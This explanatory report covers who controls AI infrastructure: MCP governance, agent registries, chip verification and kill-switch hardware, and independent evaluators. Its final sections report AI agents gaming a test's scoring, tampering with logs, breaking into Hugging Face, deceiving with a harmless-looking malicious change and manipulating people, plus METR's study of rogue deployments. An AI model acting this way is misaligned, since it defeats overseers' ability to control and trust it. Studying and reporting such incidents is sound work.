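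The lead maintainers stayed in charge of MCP after it moved to the foundation, and a rule added since then allows only them to propose changes to its governance. The foundation's governing board controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects, and a technical committee oversees the foundation's technical direction. Companies that pay for a higher membership tier get more seats.

| Tier | Governing board | Technical committee |
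|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One seat for each member | One seat for each member |
| Gold | One seat for all gold members together | None |
| Silver | None | None |
| Associate | None | None |

The Agentic AI Foundation's platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter allows only eight, and these companies have held all the places since the launch, so no other company can buy a platinum seat. The foundation has since announced 97 new members, who can at most share the single gold seat. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, new policies, additional projects and a higher limit on platinum members.

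Some people also hold roles at several levels. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the technical committee, a core maintainer co-chairs it, and another sits on both the committee and the board.

### The comparison with the IETF

Bucknall and colleagues compared these arrangements with the IETF's. Nobody has to use either body's protocols, but network effects make them hard to avoid, so whoever writes the specification has power without formal authority. They used MCP as their main case because it is the most widely used agent protocol. They did not cover geopolitics.

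The IETF has no membership. Each year it randomly selects ten regular participants to form a committee that appoints most of its leaders, usually for two years. Anyone who has attended three of the last five meetings qualifies for the draw. Twenty qualified participants can petition to remove a leader, and a second randomly drawn committee then decides by a three-quarters majority. MCP and the foundation have no procedure that lets the wider community choose or remove their leaders.

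The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, and the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this and don't want MCP to copy the IETF.

Comparing MCP with other Linux Foundation projects gives a stronger criticism of its governance, because those projects also involve large companies and fast-moving software. The funds for cloud software and for PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, both give silver members seats on their boards. Contributors to Kubernetes, a widely used cloud system, elect its seven-member steering committee. PyTorch has a lead maintainer with similar powers to MCP's, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP could give its core maintainers the same power without becoming anything like the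 IETF.

### The cost of adding security late

Bucknall and colleagues conclude, first, that security becomes harder to add as a protocol spreads. Their main example is the web, where engineers had a standard for encrypted connections by 2000, but half of the most popular sites still did not encrypt connections by default in 2017. Certificates were expensive and hard to install, and sites lost little by going without them. Encryption became normal only after a free certificate service appeared, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required it for federal websites.

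MCP already has some of the same problems. In March 2025 it adopted a method for controlling server access that many developers could not implement correctly. In a later test, 96.6% of servers with access controls had related flaws. The maintainers introduced a replacement that November but kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official developer kits pass a start-up command from a configuration file to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter the file can run any program. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes the file is trustworthy, so application developers must protect it. One proposed fix would have prevented every existing server started this way from running until its author published a new manifest.

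Bucknall and colleagues think the problem is urgent because adoption has been so fast. They cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, 15 months after the protocol's release, and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of host computers. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because an MCP server is a small program that one developer can publish on the existing internet. Many of the servers may also do very little. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) found tools in the code of only 21.7% of 62,739 listed servers, though its method could have missed some.

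The conclusion is still plausible, but Bucknall and colleagues support it with examples of slow adoption and do not measure whether MCP has fallen behind on security. Their history of the internet also includes a fast change, on 1 January 1983, when ARPANET, the US military's research network, shut off its old protocol and everyone moved to TCP/IP. The network was small and had one sponsor, which supports their advice to act early. But the switch also suggests that concentrated authority can make a protocol safer, which they admit is in tension with their other conclusion.

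### Two people with the last word

The other conclusion concerns legitimacy. MCP's stewards describe it as becoming critical infrastructure for AI, yet the people who depend on it have no say in who runs it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that lead maintainers could favour their employer's products, block features that would help a competitor, or neglect security measures their employer does not want. They do not accuse anyone of abusing this power.

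The dispute with OX Security shows how this could matter, because OX had no independent body to appeal to. Anthropic's position was defensible, since an attacker who can edit a program's configuration can often do harm anyway. But the reply came from Anthropic four months after it had given the protocol away, and the maintainers then wrote the same position into MCP's security policy.

Speed is the best argument for the present structure. In the 1980s, governments and large manufacturers backed a rival to TCP/IP called OSI, which national delegations designed in formal committees. The committees tried to accommodate everyone's interests, and their specifications were so complex that companies struggled to build compatible products. The IETF wanted working software first, and by the early 1990s many OSI committees were using email that ran on TCP/IP. A small group can also keep a design coherent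 while it changes quickly. However, only the three-year veto has an end date, so nothing obliges the lead maintainers to share power once MCP is stable.

MCP's code is also open, so anyone who dislikes its direction can fork it, or copy the code and develop it separately. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork could compete, since the companies most able to support one already belong to the foundation. The alternative DNS roots failed for much the same reason. But a fork of MCP would do less harm than a second root, because an assistant can support two protocols, whereas a domain name is useless if it leads to two places. The threat to fork is therefore a little more credible for MCP than for the DNS root, at least if one of the foundation's eight platinum members makes it.

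MCP's lead maintainers are in some ways like Jon Postel, whose authority lasted because people followed him, although Bucknall and colleagues do not compare MCP with the root servers. Unlike Postel, the maintainers have a written succession process. They also work for companies that compete with many of the protocol's users.

### The official MCP registry

MCP defines how an agent communicates with a server but does not verify the server's claimed owner. The project's official registry, a public catalogue in preview since September 2025, partly addresses this by tying server names to accounts and domains. According to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation, a publisher who logs in with GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, gets names that begin with io.github and the account's name, while one who proves control of example.com gets names that begin with com.example. Both kinds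 of name depend on the DNS, because io.github is GitHub's domain github.io written backwards.

The Model Context Protocol documentation says that marketplaces and companies should copy this registry's entries into their own registries, and that assistants should query those instead of this one. This resembles the root zone, which has one source and many publishers, except that a marketplace can leave entries out.

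The registry has no master key whose holder vouches for every server. According to the Model Context Protocol charter, its working group moderates entries and lets users flag bad ones. But removing an entry would have limited effect, since a marketplace could keep its own copy and anyone who knew the server's address could still connect.

A verified name also doesn't make a server safe. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. A careful user could have noticed that Postmark had not published it, but the name would not have revealed that its behaviour had changed. Bucknall and colleagues note that the registry has put off scanning servers' code until a later version.

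### How the Agent Name Service works

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a more ambitious proposal. It began as a research paper, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), and Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, redesigned it. They work for GoDaddy, Cisco, the security non-profit OWASP and a small AI company. An agent's name combines a version number with an ordinary domain name, as in ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com. Registration works like this:

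1. The agent's operator applies to a registration authority, giving the domain, the version and at least one address where the agent can be reached.
2. The authority checks that the operator controls the domain, for example by asking for a particular record in the DNS.
3. The authority obtains two certificates for the agent. One is the ordinary kind that websites use, and the other ties the agent's key to its full name, including the version.
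4. The authority records the registration in a transparency log, a public record designed so that anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry.
5. The authority sends the certificates to the operator, who adds DNS records that point to the log entry.

Another agent can then check only the website certificate, also compare it with a fingerprint in the DNS, or do both and check the log as well. The two stronger levels of checking need the fingerprint, which is usable only if the domain has DNSSEC signatures. Bucknall and colleagues put DNSSEC adoption below 10%, so these levels are not yet available for most domains.

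Courtney and colleagues illustrate the need for ANS with an agent that must determine whether it is about to pay $50,000 to a supplier's agent or to an impostor with a similar domain. Basic registration would not settle this, because the impostor controls its own domain and could register too. The payer would need evidence that is optional in ANS, such as an identifier for the company behind the agent.

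They also want to stop a supplier from passing an audit and then quietly changing its model. ANS requires a new version number for every change, but the authority cannot see the running software, so the log only proves which version the operator declared. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans for ANS in June, it said users could verify whether an agent's code remained "authentic and unchanged", but the April draft lists that kind of check as future work.

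### Who would hold the keys

Three sets of keys matter most. The first belongs to a private certificate authority, which signs the certificates that contain agents' full names. The second belongs to the log's operator, who signs the log. The registration authority's operator may run both the certificate authority and the log. The third is the DNS root's key, on which the DNS fingerprints depend.

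A company that ran both the registration authority and the log could forge registrations. Courtney and colleagues propose periodically publishing a fingerprint of the log on an outside ledger, which would stop the company from secretly rewriting old entries but not from adding false new ones. The draft requires no outside witnesses like those at ICANN's key ceremonies, and it leaves custody of the top-level certificate keys to be covered in a later paper on governance.

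In the first phase, agents' software would trust the certificate authority of a single registration authority. GoDaddy has already built a registry, and GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes the registration authority in it as the "central orchestrator". Later, many authorities could operate, and software would download a list of the compliant ones from a federation registry. Whoever kept that list would have the power closest to ICANN's, because software wouldn't accept certificates from an authority missing from it. The draft says only that a standards body should govern this federation.

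### Whether a registry could withdraw an agent's identity

An ANS registration authority could withdraw an identity, and in some cases would have to. If a domain changes hands, the authority must revoke the old owner's registration. Revocation is permanent and cancels the certificates. The authority also revokes a registration if the operator repeatedly fails to prove that it still controls the domain.

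A milder measure, suppression, applies when an agent's published records stop matching the log. Several independent monitors have to report the mismatch, and the authority must confirm it. Search services then drop the agent until the operator fixes the problem.

Neither measure would stop an agent from running at the same address, and software that checked only the agent's website certificate might still deal with it. An agent that lost its registration with one authority might also be able to register with another.

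The draft gives no grounds for revoking an agent that defrauds people under its own properly registered name. It leaves conduct to auditors and competing reputation services, and the project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, says that applications decide what an agent may do. ICANN similarly refused to use names as a punishment when it answered Ukraine in 2022. The restraint is sensible while there is no appeal procedure, and the draft leaves dispute arbitration, like the keys, to a future paper.

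Agent Community, a group that hopes to run a new top-level domain called .agent, takes the opposite approach. It is designing safety standards that agents would have to meet to keep their names, and a way to resolve disputes. That would give victims of a harmful agent somewhere to complain, but whoever interpreted the standards could remove competitors or unpopular agents. Agent Community acknowledges that the plan also depends on ICANN approving the domain.

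ANS has another point of control, the domain name, which its supporters tend to overlook. An agent whose name contains a domain loses that name if the registrar, the domain registry or a court takes the domain away, even though an executive of the network company Infoblox promised "no gatekeeper" in the June announcement. GoDaddy sells domains and runs an agent registry, so it could act through either business.

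### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

ANS became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026, with a technical steering committee and eleven supporting organisations. The Linux Foundation reported that one directory of agents could already verify ANS identities. The specification now consists of seven draft documents.

The IETF has not endorsed the ANS proposal by Courtney and colleagues. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and its page for the proposal listed it as an individual submission without the backing of a working group. The April version was due to expire on 15 October. Another draft submitted to the IETF, DNS-AID, would help agents find one another through the DNS, and a domain owner could use it alongside ANS.

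NIST, the US standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it has so far supported a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation and a request for comments on their security. The initiative's stated aims include cementing American dominance in the technology. Other governments might object to a registry built for that purpose, as they objected to the US government's role in the internet's root system. The ITU, a United Nations agency, has begun writing its own standards for agents.

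Much of the interest in these schemes comes from companies that sell domains or DNS services, as CircleID notes in the full title of *Every Agent Needs a Name*, which continues "and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It". Seethiraju and colleagues, who argue that the existing DNS can do the job, work for Verisign, which runs .com. They estimated that an agent's address, list of tools and security data would take 1,026 bytes, within the 1,232 that fit safely in a single DNS packet. By their figures, between 1% and 5% of servers with tools have lists too long to fit, but the DNS could still deliver those by a slower method.

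The effort might also matter less than its supporters hope. Kenny Huang, who chairs the board of Taiwan's domain registry, argues in the CircleID article *How the AI Computing Paradigm Is Deconstructing Internet Governance* that large AI companies are building private networks that bypass the DNS. If most agents stayed on such networks, each company would decide for itself which agents to recognise.

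### One root or several

*AgentDNS* (2025) proposes a single root service that would assign names, search for agents, check identities, handle billing and forward each request to the agent that provides the service. Its operator would have far more power than anyone has over the DNS root, whose operators never see the traffic between a user and a website. The AgentDNS operator could read, block or charge for requests, and an outage would stop work at once because cached names would not help.

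Agents need unique names for the same reason websites do. But a registry that builds its names on domains gets uniqueness from the DNS and doesn't need a new root. Two registries can then describe the same agent without confusion over its identity. If one rates it as reliable and the other doesn't, users learn something from the disagreement.

Search can be divided in the same way. The *ARD Specification* describes a common method for searching many registries, and an ANS search tool already supports it. CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* reports on another identity scheme that uses the DNS. These systems can coexist as long as they leave the assignment of names to the DNS.

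Revocation is harder to divide among competing registries. Suppose a company sells a domain, and the new owner registers an agent with a different authority from the one the old owner used. The first authority might not notice the sale until its next check, and until then both registrations would look valid. The registries therefore need to share revocations quickly, or agents will have to consult several of them before any important transaction.

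Someone also has to decide which registries to trust. On the web, browser makers choose which certificate authorities their software accepts, and Courtney and colleagues suggest a body like the one in which browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules. For agents, the companies that make the most popular assistants would probably choose which registries to accept. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all hold platinum seats at the Agentic AI Foundation, so even with many registries, the same few companies could decide which agents can do business.

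## Control of verification hardware in AI chips

A registry can refuse to recognise an AI agent, but the agent can keep running. Whoever controls the chips it runs on could stop it. Some researchers want verification hardware that could report a chip's location, prove what the chip has computed, or shut it down unless an authority renews its licence.

Governments could use such hardware to enforce export controls and to verify international agreements on AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but often can't tell where a chip has gone once a foreign buyer resells it. If states ever agreed to limit the training of dangerous AI models, each would want proof that the others were complying, without having to show rivals how its own models work.

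In 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers set out an early version of the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the report to support location checks, limits on networking chips together, control by several parties, and remote enforcement. Aarne then helped develop a more general design for ARIA, a British research funding agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of that design.

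### One design, step by step

Suppose a treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to train one model, and a company wants to prove that it stayed under the limit.

Each of the company's AI chips sits in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a secure element, a small second processor that Petrie and colleagues call the guarantee processor. This processor can read the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip, and it holds a private key for signing statements. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a detection circuit erases the key and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

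During training, the guarantee processors count the operations behind each intermediate result and attach a signed receipt when they pass it on. A simple running total would count some work twice, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the study, shows with an example. One chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and returns it marked 3,000. If the first chip adds that to its own 2,000, it reports 5,000 operations when only 3,000 took place. The receipts therefore list the source of each contribution, so that overlapping work counts once. At the end, the processors condense the receipts into one signed report stating that the training stayed below the limit.

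An outside verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, and doesn't need to see the model or even the exact total. The verifier also has to rule out an undisclosed larger model. To help with this, the company can produce receipts for everything else its chips did and show that the receipts account for the chips' full capacity. This only works if the verifier knows how many chips the company has.

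To check a chip's location, the verifier sends it a message from a server in a known place and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because light can't travel farther than that and back in that time. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by moving its key to another device, which the enclosure is meant to prevent.

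The last step is to update the rules in the guarantee processor, since they will contain mistakes and become outdated. The processor accepts new software that carries the right signatures. But owners might not want to install stricter rules. One remedy in *Technical Options* is to require each chip to have a regularly renewed licence that states the oldest version of the rules the chip may use. If the licence expires or the rules are too old, the processor blocks the chip. Owners could deliver licences on a storage device, so the chips wouldn't need an internet connection.

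### Where the power lies

Whoever signs the updates can change the rules for every chip. An update can also change which parties must approve later updates, so a group with enough signatures could permanently exclude the others.

The power to sign licences is cruder but just as great. A chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block any command to switch off. The only reliable way to switch it off is therefore to design it to stop unless its licence is regularly renewed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports this design as a "pause button" for AI development, with a trusted authority in charge of renewals.

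*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to make such a switch hard to remove. Thousands of small security blocks are spread throughout the chip, and each controls an essential function, such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. To authorise further use, a block generates a random number, and the owner forwards it to the authority, which signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

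Petrie's design makes the switch robust, but whoever holds the authorisation keys controls all the blocks. He leaves open who should hold them, and mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as options.

Location checks can create the same power. If a chip shuts down when it can't confirm where it is, the operator of the reference server can disable it by ignoring its messages. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the messages anonymous, so that the operator can't single out one owner, and placing servers in several countries. But they concede that an operator could refuse to answer anonymous messages.

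The holder of the DNS root's key signs a public list that anyone can copy and check. A chip licensing authority would have a different kind of power, because it would decide who may compute, and nobody could use a copy of someone else's licence. If a government asked the authority to cut off another country, as Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022, the authority could comply by letting that country's licences expire.

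### Sharing the power to sign

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the ARIA study, proposes a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. Chips would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Each set of rules would expire after, for example, three months, so that owners had to install the next set.

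But if the approvers couldn't agree on new rules in time, every chip would lock. The proposed solution is to let some of them extend the old rules, and it is hard to say how many that should be. With three approvers, the options are:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can make the chips lock | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One | All three together | One state secretly keeps the old rules for its own chips after agreeing to stricter ones |
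| Two | Any two | Two states make demands of the third |
| Three | Any one | One state makes demands of the other two |

New rules could require signatures from k of n members instead of all of them. Major states would probably resist this, because the others could combine against them, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only one country uses. A state can block a change alone only if it holds more than n − k votes (the study's threshold of "at least" n − k is one vote too few). If new rules need five of seven votes, a state with two can't stop the other five.

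Licences raise a similar choice. If a signature from any one of several states is enough, owners lose the use of their chips only if all those states refuse, which protects owners from a hostile government. If every state has to sign, any one of them can stop a dangerous training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* compares this arrangement to "distributing a veto". The same licence can't provide both protections, so its designers have to decide whether they worry more about a reckless developer or an abusive government.

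Threshold signatures also wouldn't let a committee vote on each licence. Petrie's illustrative figures include a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, too many for people to consider individually even at ceremonies far more frequent than ICANN's. Computers would have to sign automatically, and the committee members would instead agree on a policy for those computers. As with the root's key, the members would need to be under different governments.

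Sharing the keys does not help if the hardware has a hidden flaw. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the guarantee processor's design to be public. The processor is much simpler than an AI chip, so publishing its design need not reveal the chipmaker's trade secrets. Inspectors could take apart randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. *Technical Options* also suggests using three processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result when their outputs differ.

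The study's most ambitious safeguard is to fix limits in advance. A baseline set of rules, which it compares to a bill of rights, would always allow work on small groups of chips, and perhaps the use of models that the authorities had already approved as safe. Another option is a ratchet, under which rules could only become looser. Both would restrain whoever held the keys, but nobody could force owners to fix a mistake in the baseline, and a ratchet would prevent the authorities from tightening the rules if they discovered a new danger. A general ban on abusive rules would be even harder to implement, because someone would have to define abuse precisely enough for a processor to detect it.

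Petrie and colleagues first envisioned chips that would enforce rules without revealing their location or activity to anyone. They now think this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. They suggest that the best way to stay close to the original idea is to use the hardware only for verification, with no forced updates. Owners could then prove compliance or refuse, and other states would respond to a refusal by ordinary means. This would remove the central power instead of dividing it, but the chips could only expose violations, not prevent them.

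### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes built-in controls. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He said the company's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, and argued that any kill switch would be a single point of failure. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a back door that let officials read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the back door undermined users' trust.

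The comparison fits licences better than location reports. A signed reply that places a chip within a few hundred kilometres reveals little and can't turn anything off. A public design wouldn't be a secret back door either, and the ARIA study proposes enforcement only on specialised AI chips. But a compulsory licence is a kill switch, and its supporters accept that its keys are a weak point.

Petrie notes that someone who stole the licensing keys could issue unlimited licences, while someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. He recommends backing up the keys in several places, keeping them in tamper-resistant storage, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring a quorum of independent parties to approve each use. Licences that last for days would give operators time to restore a broken connection.

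These measures partly conflict, since each backup is one more thing to steal. Destruction looks worse than theft, which would leave the chips about as free as they are today. But recovering from a theft would be difficult. Petrie wants the public keys built permanently into the circuits so that no one can change them, which would also prevent the owners of existing chips from switching to a new key.

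### The state that holds the keys

A government could use licences against political opponents, foreign competitors or a whole country. *International Security Applications* answers that several states should have to approve the rules, and that participating states could write limits into their laws or constitutions. It adds that governments convinced of AI's dangers will want some oversight anyway, and might choose a more intrusive form.

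The problem with this answer is that demand for such hardware now comes mainly from American export controls. These controls are meant to let one state decide who gets advanced chips, so the United States has no reason to accept licences that any of several states could sign. Petrie and colleagues expect export controls to help pay for early versions, which an international body could later take over and improve. But by then the United States might already hold the signing keys, and an update could transfer them only if Washington agreed to sign it.

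Other governments are already suspicious of American chips. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, which the US government had just allowed back on sale in China, contained a back door. Nvidia denied it. If chips really did need a licence controlled from the United States, foreign buyers would have a much stronger reason to look for other suppliers.

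### Weak tamper resistance

All these arrangements assume that a chip can protect its keys from an owner who has time to take it apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether current chips can do this. It says licences added to existing chips through software are very unlikely to withstand attack by a state, although security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no working prototypes. *Technical Options* does mention an early prototype that measures power use, but it is far from a sealed product.

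Better enclosures exist for other hardware. *Technical Options* counted four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody has publicly broken these four, but someone broke an older IBM device of the same kind. It is unclear how well the current ones would resist an attack by a state. Engineers would also have to adapt the enclosures to AI chips, which give off far more heat.

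The study proposes starting with enclosures that reveal tampering and relying on inspectors to notice it. It estimates that such enclosures could be ready in one to three years, and that a full system could follow in two to four if chipmakers can integrate it easily. The proposed research programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Detecting tampering would still not deter a state willing to break the rules openly.

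Even a perfect enclosure couldn't reveal a user's intentions. The chip can't distinguish a search for security flaws by someone who wants to repair them from one by someone who wants to exploit them.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chip smuggling harder. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allowed three ways of tracking exported chips: inspections of data centres, statements by companies, or location signals from the chips themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026 (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's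 requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, but by Faisal's account the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, neither of which needs a licence key.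 A 2025 press report, reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, warned that the original bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches later.

Without waiting for a law to require it, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would make neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States install its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and how long the chips take to reply. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which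 is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai but not always from the Malaysian city across the strait.

This doesn't contradict Reber's post, since Fleet Intelligence is tracking software and not a kill switch. But Reber was defending software that customers choose to use, and these customers will be required to use Fleet Intelligence.

The case for a key inside the chip is strongest where inspectors could otherwise check only labels. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. A replica without the original chip's key couldn't have signed a reply. Timed replies can't locate a chip that is still in a crate or a warehouse, so Avellar and Grunewald would combine them with inspections.

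The Commerce Department's export bureau could check where exported AI chips are, but it is short of money and relies on outdated technology. Exporters could do the checking, but they profit from the sales they would be checking. Independent auditors could do it if the bureau accredited them, but no accreditation system exists yet. For now, the company that sells the chips also supplies the software that checks their location.

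## Independent evaluators of frontier AI models

AI developers also control most of what outsiders can learn about their models. An evaluator may want to know whether a model can break into computers, whether it would deceive the people supervising it, or how much it speeds up its developer's research. The developer holds much of the evidence, and some of it concerns models that nobody outside the company has used.

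Evaluators need a developer's permission to begin their work, and often to continue it, unlike root server operators, which fund themselves and hold their own copies of the file they publish. Evaluators also have to interpret what they find, while operators only have to copy a file correctly.

### From access agreement to published finding

The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested a procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The test examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

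METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how METR evaluated AI agents at AI companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR sent the companies a draft of its public report a week before publication. They could suggest corrections but had no right to approve the report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

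The companies still had considerable control. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without METR telling the public. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. For example, it avoided inviting comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. Those choices may all have been reasonable, but readers can't judge them without knowing what METR left out.

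### Who pays and who grants access

METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the Commerce Department's NIST. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Both institutes have relied on developers' cooperation.

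| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, the UK institute and an EU contract | Each developer | METR, and the developer as far as their agreement allows |
| AI Security Institute | The British government | Each developer | The government, and the developer where it has secured confidentiality |
| CAISI | The US government | Each developer | The government, and the developer where it has secured confidentiality |

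Public money therefore removes evaluators' financial dependence on developers, but evaluators still need developers to give them access to models. METR accepts free tokens, or model usage, from the companies it assesses. It could probably pay for them, since its largest known investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth, less than 1% of the money it had just raised. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the developer did not want to share.

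Evaluators can also cause harm. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident during security tests run by the UK institute, in which AI agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. The institute published a report on the incident. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target.

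### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, an AI safety organisation, and the third was a METR contractor from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice because the initial data had gaps.

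The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

This was far more than the public could have learned from OpenAI's account alone, but the investigation was narrow. OpenAI defined the period in question as 7 to 13 July, although related activity had started earlier. The investigators could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

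The investigators also had too little time to read all the records, so they relied heavily on analysis by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a small part in the incident. One AI analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless description. The investigators had no specific evidence that the analysis was intentionally misleading, but they depended on OpenAI for the records, the time to study them and most of the analysis.

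METR's report stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The statement limits what OpenAI could have hidden by editing, but it can't cover evidence that the investigators never saw.

### Anthropic's new terms and the November redactions

Anthropic once had more power over METR's reports than OpenAI seems to have had over this one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

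METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed questions, among other faults.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a different arrangement, under which a METR team would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but kept the right to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether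 it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

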